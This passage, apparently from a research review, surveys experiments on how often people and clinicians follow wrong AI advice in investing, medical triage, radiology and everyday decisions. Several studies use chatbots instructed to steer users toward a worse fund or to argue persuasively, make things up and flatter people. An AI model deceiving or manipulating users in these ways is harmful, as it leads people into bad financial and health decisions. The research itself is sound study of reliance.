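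Bad advice from humans also led investors to choose the worse provider. When other participants earned a commission for promoting that provider, 48.8% of investors chose the better one. When the promoters were people who said they worked as financial advisers, 38.4% did, which was not reliably different from the 34.8% for the two chatbot versions combined. Much of the chatbot's effect may therefore come from getting bad advice from any source, and an investor who stopped using the chatbot might get equally bad advice elsewhere.

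The chatbot in this experiment was also instructed to argue for a provider, whereas a chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake has no such instruction. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model a neutral question about 1,000 randomly drawn investment amounts, it identified the better provider 99% of the time. The 29.3 points therefore better indicate what a company could do by deliberately steering its customers than how much damage ordinary errors cause.

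### Medical answers

Experimenters can't ethically give patients dangerous advice to see who follows it, so most health studies use invented cases or ask people what they would do.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, later published in *NEJM AI*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an old OpenAI model, answer 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. Four physicians checked the AI's answers, and 44% of the answers fell into a low-accuracy group.

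In the part of the study most relevant to reliance, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing their source. They judged low-accuracy AI answers valid 87% of the time, compared with 95% for high-accuracy AI answers and 81% for doctors' answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, their trust in the low-accuracy answers averaged 4.06. Their stated tendency to follow the advice averaged 3.85 for low-accuracy answers and 4.00 for high-accuracy answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

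"Low accuracy" doesn't always mean wrong here. An answer got that label even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The participants were also only imagining themselves as the patient, and they said they would probably look for more information (3.88) and seek medical attention (3.66), so someone who intended to follow the advice might still check it first. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, notes that the doctors used for comparison were volunteers on a forum and may not have given their most thorough answers.

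Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found much more scepticism. They showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about common health problems. The researchers had labelled five of the replies inaccurate themselves, without a clinician's review. Between 11% and 36% of participants thought each inaccurate reply was accurate. Average willingness to follow the inaccurate replies ranged from 2.4 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 to 5.9 for the accurate ones.

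The two studies' results probably differ because some errors are much easier to spot than others. One of Denecke and Gabarron's replies said heartburn is never dangerous, and only 11% of people thought it accurate. The reply that fooled the most people, 36%, attributed a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration, which sounds plausible. A single rate for "wrong medical advice" would hide this difference.

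Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, observed real conversations between people and chatbots. In 2024 they gave 1,298 UK adults invented medical scenarios from a set of ten, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

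When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

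Users often left out important symptoms, so the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Users also left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The chatbots suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers were correct. Users were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

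Some users also received bad advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues did not report results separately for right and wrong advice, so their study can't be used to calculate how often users followed wrong answers. It matters for estimating harm because it shows that a model's own error rate can be far below the failure rate of the people using it. Only a patient who follows a false reassurance has overrelied on the model, but one who overlooks a correct warning may suffer as much.

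The models in that study are now old, but a newer product also misjudged urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) evaluates a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In a deliberately demanding test with 60 written cases, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. No patients took part, so we don't know how many would have followed those recommendations.

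### The results side by side

The table compares these studies with Shaw and Nave's first experiment. A blank cell means the researchers did not report the figure and it can't be calculated from their published results.

| Study | Task | Share of AI answers that were wrong | Accuracy without AI | Follow rate, wrong advice | Effect of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Trick questions | About 50% | 45.8% | 79.8% | 14.3 points |
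| Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid groups with accuracy data | Film details | 89–94% | 27.5% | | 33.5 to 53.2 points (18.3 if "I don't know" counts as wrong) |
| Greubel and colleagues, neutral chatbot | Choice of fund provider | About 50% | 63.7% | 65.6% | 29.3 points |
| Shekar and colleagues | Rating medical answers | 50% "low accuracy" | | | |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Rating health advice | 33% | | | |
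| Bean and colleagues | Choosing medical care | 44% (models alone) | About 43% (all groups combined) | | |

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The two follow rates in the table average about 73%, but that average depends on which errors the researchers planted and how they presented them, so it doesn't describe any chatbot people use.

Researchers plant errors in these experiments far more often than models make them on their own. GPT-5 mini was wrong about the funds 1% of the time when asked neutrally, but gave bad advice in about half the experimental conversations. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right on the others.

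The error rate can determine whether advice helps or hurts overall. In the Bayreuth experiment, good advice raised correct choices by 23.6 points and bad advice lowered them by 29.3. If half the advice is bad, the average change is 0.5 × 23.6 − 0.5 × 29.3, a loss of about 3 points. If 1% is bad, it is 0.99 × 23.6 − 0.01 × 29.3, a gain of about 23 points. Both figures assume that people respond to each recommendation as they did in the experiment. Estimating the harm from a real product therefore requires that product's error rate as well as the effect of a wrong answer.

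People may also respond differently when errors are rare. Frequent errors could make people more suspicious, but only if they find out about them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report that an always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time without feedback and 21% with it. After months of good answers, people might be more likely to follow a rare wrong one than any of these figures suggest, but experiments that last a few minutes can't test this.

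The questions are also unusually hard. People who don't know the answer are more likely to accept the AI's, so hard questions probably raise the follow rate. But people would get fewer hard questions right on their own, so wrong AI answers have less room to lower their accuracy. The 39-point and 12-point falls in the Bayreuth experiment show how much the effect can vary even with the same task and chatbot.

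Little was at stake, even where researchers paid for accuracy. Each film question was worth 10 cents. In the Bayreuth experiment, the payment formula meant that choosing the wrong provider cost an investor at most about 9 pence on average, out of typical earnings of £4.46. Nobody in the study by Bean and colleagues was actually ill. People deciding about their own savings or chest pain have more reason to check, though they may also be frightened or in a hurry. People relied on AI somewhat less for the film questions when they were offered small payments, but that doesn't show what large stakes would do.

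Finally, ratings of what people would do can't be combined with records of what they did. The pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire warning had said that such a warning was not enough to justify doing so. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026) found that the evidence on using chatbots to assess symptoms also rested largely on intentions. Even experiments that record decisions seldom record how people reached them. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few directly measured whether people doubted an answer or tried to check it. A low follow rate could mean that people checked the answer, or just that they disliked the chatbot.

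## How often do professionals follow wrong AI advice?

In experiments, wrong AI advice has lowered health professionals' accuracy by between almost nothing and about 30 percentage points compared with working unaided. Accuracy tends to fall less for experienced professionals than for beginners, but the size of this difference varies widely between studies.

### An AI tool that did not exist

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the best-known experiment, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a scan looks. Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The product didn't exist, and the researchers had set the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all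 correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the tool, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, the figures near 80% come from cases where the AI's advice was correct, so they don't show how well the radiologists did alone. Correct suggestions probably raised those figures, and if so, the differences overstate the effect of a wrong answer. The results also don't show how often radiologists followed wrong advice, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion could still have chosen another wrong category.

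With a simulated tool, researchers can choose when the advice is wrong and study more errors in one session than a good product might make in months. The experiment is therefore solid evidence that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists, including very experienced ones. It can't show how often this happens in a clinic, because the tool was wrong on 30% of the test cases, far more than the systems hospitals use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. A planted error can also fall on an easy scan, where a real tool would rarely be wrong.

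The experiment could also make the problem look too small, since AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when AI errors are rare.

### Compared with working alone

In a 2021 pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions unaided, then saw the verdict of a fictitious AI and answered again. When the verdict was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct management plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. The fall in correct management plans matters more for harm, because a wrong diagnosis harms patients through the wrong treatment.

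The effect was much smaller in a 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Its participants also answered before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points, and correct feedback raised it by 13.4.

Both studies tested the effect of wrong AI verdicts. Taib and colleagues (2026), whose work Sánchez also reviews, tested what happens when an AI fails to flag a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. That 32-point drop is close to the 38-point drop among Skitka's students when their flight aid gave no alert. The exact figure is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately included many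 AI errors in the test set.

Doctors don't seem especially likely to believe wrong advice because it comes from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

### Advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which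 the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations got the main diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 points. On a broader score that also covered the physicians' evidence and proposed next steps, the adjusted difference was 14.0 points.

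These differences are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the fall in correct diagnoses on the cases with errors was about twice as large, at 29 points before adjustment and 37 after. It was probably larger still among physicians who read the wrong advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. But a physician who spotted one error may have begun to doubt the correct recommendations too, in which case doubling overstates the fall.

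Qazi and colleagues had no group without AI, so their figures, like those for mammograms, compare wrong advice with mostly right advice. They also had no untrained group. As Sánchez points out, the trial therefore can't show whether training helps, only that wrong advice still affected physicians who had taken this course.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used errors that a model made on its own. They asked 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 published cases. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without a language model. The other three groups each saw GPT-4's answer as either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation,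 a list of five possible diagnoses with the most likely first, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | Cases where the model's first diagnosis was wrong (of 20) | Follow rate, wrong advice | Follow rate, right advice | Accuracy compared with no AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5 | 25–31% | 81–90% | +5.0 |
| List of five | 7 | 63–80% | 75–88% | +2.5 |
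| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30% | 91–94% | +12.2 |

The ranges are there because Spitzer and colleagues reported results separately for cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Following the list means giving its first diagnosis. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning followed right advice more than 60 points more often than wrong advice, compared with a gap of 13 points among the puzzle solvers in Shaw and Nave's first study. The radiologists shown reasoning could often tell when the model was wrong, but those shown a list of five diagnoses mostly could not. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it.

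That explanation is plausible, but the model made different errors in each format, and the seven cases it got wrong in the list format may also have been harder for people. When the researchers kept only the cases that the model got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant benefit. The radiologists also didn't answer before seeing the model's advice, so the follow rates probably overstate how many errors the model caused.

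*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 223 physicians and nurses judged from photographs of wounds whether moisture had softened the surrounding skin. They first worked without AI, then made 1,338 decisions with recommendations, some of them wrong, from an image classifier rather than a language model. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a right recommendation as with a wrong one. At that ratio, a clinician who is right half the time after wrong advice would be right 91% of the time after right advice. Overall, adding the AI made no clear difference to accuracy.

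Participants may be less likely to look for errors in a tool's advice if they don't know that it can be wrong. In an earlier wound study, Kücking and colleagues' *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), the researchers told people that they would see recommendations but not that these could be wrong.

### In working hospitals

Trials in real clinics avoid the inflated error rates of these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,069 patients of 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. About two thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot named PreA for three and a half minutes before their appointment. PreA then produced a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, and the specialist spent about 15 seconds reading it. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients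 who used PreA without staff support than for those who did not use it.

To look for automation bias, Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could distinguish specialists' notes on patients who had used the PreA chatbot from their notes on other patients. It did little better than chance, with an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect. They also found no significant difference between the two sets of notes in any of five parts, from the patient's history to the treatment plan. They call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

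The analysis tested for copied content, which the trial's design already made unlikely: specialists saw the report on the patient's phone so that they could not paste it into their notes. The researchers didn't plant errors or separately analyse the notes from cases where the report was wrong. If 5% of the reports named the wrong diagnosis and the specialists believed every one of those, a classifier would still have almost nothing to detect, because the other 95% of notes would be unaffected and the 5% would contain ordinary diagnoses in the doctors' own words.

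Other results suggest that the reports did influence decisions. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated PreA useful or very useful in their decision-making, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions among the features they valued most. To find out how specialists responded to wrong advice, researchers would have to identify the wrong reports and compare the resulting diagnoses with those of similar patients who had not used PreA.

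The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, which Sánchez summarises, comes closer to measuring harm. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two readers examine each scan. Readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If readers had often overlooked cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds in the AI group. The rates of these cancers were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

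The MASAI trial is compatible with the large effect that Taib and colleagues measured, because the lack of an AI flag reduces detection only for the cancers the AI misses. Suppose it misses ten cancers in every 100. If readers find 39% of those ten instead of 71%, they detect about three fewer. They need to find only four more among the other 90 to detect more cancers overall. MASAI measured this net result, so some women may have been worse off with AI even though the group as a whole was not.

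### Does expertise protect?

Two imaging experiments, the mammography study and *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readers at three levels of experience. In the second, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes flagged aneurysms that weren't there. The table shows how many percentage points wrong advice took off each group's results.

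| | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly (wrong suggestion compared with right) | 59.9 | 56.5 | 36.8 |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable (false alarm compared with no AI) | 40.0 | 13.3 | 0 |

Experience reduced the fall in accuracy by about two fifths for mammograms and eliminated it for brain scans, but each figure for brain scans is based on only 30 readings with AI and 30 without. In the radiography study, wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, twice the average fall for all participants.

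Kücking and colleagues found that the odds of a correct decision were 1.89 times as high for clinicians with longer work experience, 1.40 times as high for those with relevant formal qualifications and 2.44 times as high for those who had done well without AI. If these advantages multiply, a clinician with all three would have about 6.5 times the odds of a colleague with none, which is less than the tenfold difference in odds between right and wrong advice. These figures describe overall accuracy, so they don't show whether experienced clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Being a physician rather than a nurse made no significant difference, and neither did trust in AI.

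*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that expertise protects people from wrong AI advice. When members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 15 to 21 points, depending on how the AI explained its answer. In a separate task, 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs, and wrong advice changed their accuracy by no more than about 2 points.

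However, this small fall in accuracy is weak evidence that the physicians resisted wrong advice. Without AI, they put the correct disease first only 11.5% of the time. If they did about as well on the images that the AI got wrong, following every wrong suggestion could have lowered their accuracy on those images by only about 11.5 points.

A group of 320 medical students who did the same task offers a fairer comparison. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. Some of the deferential participants may not have known the diagnoses that the AI got wrong, and would then have been classed as deferential whether or not they trusted it.

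The physicians' resistance also depended on when they saw the advice. Among those who saw explanations from a language model, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the research, says the team had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians. Average final accuracy was about the same in either order.

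Experts may also follow wrong advice less often because they follow any advice less often. Xu and colleagues found that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that people tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most. This could explain the results of a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), also in Sánchez's review, in which 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts.

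The mammography results look more like good judgement, since very experienced radiologists apparently resisted bad advice without rejecting good advice. They scored only 2.6 points higher than inexperienced radiologists when the AI's suggestions were right, but 25.7 points higher when the suggestions were wrong.

Sánchez offers the untested hypothesis that clinicians use AI well when they can check it easily, for example by looking at a spot it has marked on a scan. A diagnosis in fluent prose takes about as much work to check as to reach independently. Older evidence from aviation suggests that easy checks aren't enough. The professional pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire warning could have checked their other instruments. Lawyers have also filed court papers with citations that a chatbot invented, which a quick search would have exposed.

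Expertise may also weaken as professionals get used to AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began to use AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. A different mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. If the endoscopists' skills did decline, doctors who train with AI from the start may be easier to mislead than the experienced readers in these experiments, many of whom learned to read scans without it.

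## What makes people more or less likely to catch an error?

People who quickly learn that a chatbot's answers were wrong become much less likely to follow its next wrong answer. Most other factors researchers have tested, such as a warm style or a more detailed display, change how much advice people accept but don't make them better at spotting errors. Payment and expertise also matter, but a developer has little control over either.

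### Finding out that the advisor was wrong

In four experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether people stop following a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's initial answer, and the researchers counted how often people switched.

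| Experiment | The fifth question | Told the correct answer each time? | Switched, advisor always right before | Switched, advisor half right before | Switched, advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 123 students | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, 128 students | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, students who talked to a chatbot | The one they were surest of and had right | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
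| Third, students who talked to a chatbot | The one they were surest of and had right | No | 38% | | 48% |
| Fourth, US adults with a chatbot | One they felt sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| Fourth, US adults with a human advisor | One they felt sure about | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

When people got feedback, they relied far more on a chatbot with a good record than on one with a bad record. The record made no detectable difference without feedback, and the 10-point gap in the third experiment could be due to chance.

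The third experiment is the most useful for estimating harm. Everyone had the fifth question right at first, so every switch was a mistake. Participants were so sure of their answers that the researchers estimated the chance of a random switch at about 3%. When people had no feedback, the always-wrong chatbot therefore turned about 45 of every 100 correct answers into wrong ones.

Feedback reduced people's reliance on the chatbot but didn't end it. In the first experiment, 61% of people sided with the chatbot on a question they were unsure about, even though they had just seen it get four questions wrong in a row. People also seem to trust a chatbot until they have evidence against it. In the fourth experiment, the chatbot persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisors.

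The researchers had instructed these chatbots to argue for a position as persuasively as possible and allowed them to make things up. The chatbots rarely backed down, but when they did, their success rate fell from 71% to 8%. A chatbot that makes an honest mistake may back down more readily when a user objects, and would then mislead fewer people.

In another part of the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line message naming the "correct answer". Without feedback, 16% of them switched after an always-wrong record, compared with 48% of those who had a conversation. Most chatbots give reasons but don't press people to accept an answer, so their influence probably falls between the two.

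The experiments also gave people immediate feedback that was always correct, which is unusual. Programmers get similar feedback when code fails to run. But the man who takes apixaban once a day instead of twice may feel well for months, which would seem to confirm the chatbot's answer.

### Accepting less advice or choosing better

People who follow fewer wrong answers may just be following less advice, right or wrong. If they have become better at spotting errors, the gap between their follow rates for right and wrong advice should widen. Suppose a chatbot gives a woman 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a news story about AI mistakes lowers her follow rate from 90% to 70% for the right ones and from 80% to 60% for the wrong ones. She follows 16 fewer right answers and four fewer wrong ones, but the gap is still 10 points.

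In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was wrong for 25% of the cars. They overrode wrong advice on 9.7% of all trials, or 39% of the trials where the advice was wrong (9.7 ÷ 25). They followed 61% of the wrong advice and 72% of the right advice, a gap of only 11 points. When they overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

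Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, written explanations, or both. In a different experiment, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of clarifying questions. Its 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock, and half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing a recommendation. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the person needed it installed within one week.

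| Change to the system | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices: separate verdicts and explanations added | 67.8% → 77.4% | 56.2% → 64.6% | 11.6 → 12.8 |
| Everyday decisions: clarifying questions added | 61% → 76% | 39% → 52% | 22 → 24 |

Both changes made people accept more advice, right or wrong, and barely changed the gap. Accuracy in the car experiment still rose by 5.1 points, because the AI was right three times out of four. If it had been right about only 40% of the cars and people had responded the same way, accuracy would have fallen by about a point (0.4 × 9.6 − 0.6 × 8.4 = −1.2).

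In the car experiment, the extra acceptance came from cars whose photograph and specification verdicts agreed. For those cars, people followed wrong advice 75% of the time when shown the separate verdicts, up from 62.5% without them. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made no difference. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement between the verdicts was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake.

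In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people who answered the assistant's questions accepted more recommendations, which was partly reasonable because the recommendations they received matched their preferences. But that doesn't explain why they also accepted more recommendations that broke their requirements. They spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. They were also more likely to accept a recommendation if the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it concerned something else (43%). Being asked about a topic may have made them think the assistant had dealt with it.

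Feedback also seems to teach people how far to trust an advisor without making them better at judging a particular claim. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, half of the final arguments were true and half were false. The false ones succeeded 82% of the time and the true ones 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. Learning how far to trust a chatbot is enough protection when it is nearly always wrong, but not when it is usually right.

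People were better at rejecting false claims when they were already sure of the answer. Across the four experiments, true arguments were only about 1 point more persuasive than false ones when people were 50% confident in their own answer, but about 17 points more persuasive when they were 90% confident. People mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know, which is when they are least able to reject false claims. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

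### Warm and chatty styles

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions for which online sources tend to be misleading. One asked which non-primates were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but many sources name Asian elephants. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong for half the questions. Some participants saw a neutral version of the answer, while others saw the same content rewritten with emojis, a friendly sign-off and the opening "Amazing question!"

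The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version. Warmth probably increases acceptance of answers in general, because the estimated effect for right answers was nearly as large. Yazan and colleagues emphasise, however, that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers.

The warm style didn't detectably lower accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who agreed with the warm chatbot might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer. If so, warmth would raise the follow rate more than it raises the effect of a wrong answer.

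McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the assistant wrote more conversationally. The researchers measured credibility and trust, so the result doesn't show whether people would act on the false information.

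Flattery may have a similar influence. Jones and colleagues found that people were more likely to switch when the chatbot flattered them. The link held when the researchers counted only flattery in the chatbot's opening message. However, they did not assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations could explain it.

### Who checks, and what checking achieves

Yazan and colleagues let participants use any other source and used a browser extension to record the pages they opened. Checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open a website. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked it.

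Visiting more websites didn't make people more accurate either, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree. Checking a drug dose against the leaflet should work better. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but individuals did no better on the questions where they used those tools more, so the people who use them may simply be more accurate to begin with. People who knew more about chatbots checked no more often than others, but they found the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they read.

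Vague suspicion does little to stop people from accepting a wrong answer. At the end of their study, Zheng and colleagues pointed out each planted error and asked whether the participant had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the error had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong had accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Participants were recalling what they had noticed after being told about the error, but the difference is large and suggests that people need to find the specific mistake before they will reject an answer.

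How easily people find an error depends on where the evidence is. In a pilot for the same study, 21 people each reviewed one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and one with a factual error that contradicted its own source. Six caught the broken requirement, which they could find by rereading the task. Only one caught the factual error, which could be found only by opening the source.

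Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage checking. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button that checked it, and some could choose whether to click. The icon alone had no effect. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. Trust fell only among participants who clicked, and those who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with.

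### Sources, stated uncertainty and warnings

In a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, people answered medical questions with an AI search tool that sometimes expressed uncertainty. According to Zheng and colleagues, people relied less on answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person, with wording like "I'm not certain". Participants could also search the web. Yazan and colleagues report that these searches reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but that people with AI still did worse than people without it.

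In the second study (2025), Kim and colleagues added explanations or links to sources to the AI's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources helped them reject wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it. The car-price results are consistent with this, since the explanations there described the AI's reasoning and added no new evidence about the car.

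Stated uncertainty can improve people's choices only if the chatbot expresses more of it when it is more likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer equally, the hedge is just a general warning, and general warnings often fail to change behavior. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Jones and colleagues told participants that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically, but most still followed its advice.

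Specific warnings look more promising, though there is still little evidence for them. In another study that Blanchard and colleagues review, people detected more errors in three tasks after they read descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. For a medicines chatbot, a notice that it sometimes gets dosing intervals wrong would probably help more than a notice that it can make mistakes, because the patient would know which line to check.

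### Stated trust

Several of these experiments also compared what people said about a chatbot with what they did. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people rated the always-wrong chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still followed it on the last question. In the second, people recognised that the always-wrong chatbot had made more errors than the always-right one, but followed both equally often. Clarifying questions made Zheng and colleagues' participants accept more errors without changing how much they said they trusted the assistant.

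Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, and found no detectable link between how much they said they trusted a chatbot's answers and how often they said they double-checked them (a correlation of 0.01). This is weak evidence about behaviour, because it compares one survey answer with another. When Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did, those who reported more trust checked less and agreed more with wrong answers. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

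A trust survey may therefore help identify which users seldom check. It is a poor way to find out whether a product change has affected reliance, because behaviour can shift while stated trust stays the same. There is also reason to doubt people's own reports of how often they check. Only 8.5% of Pyae's respondents said they rarely verified anything, whereas 32% of the participants in Yazan and colleagues' study never opened an ordinary website, although these were different groups doing different things.

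### Do people catch fewer errors as errors become rarer?

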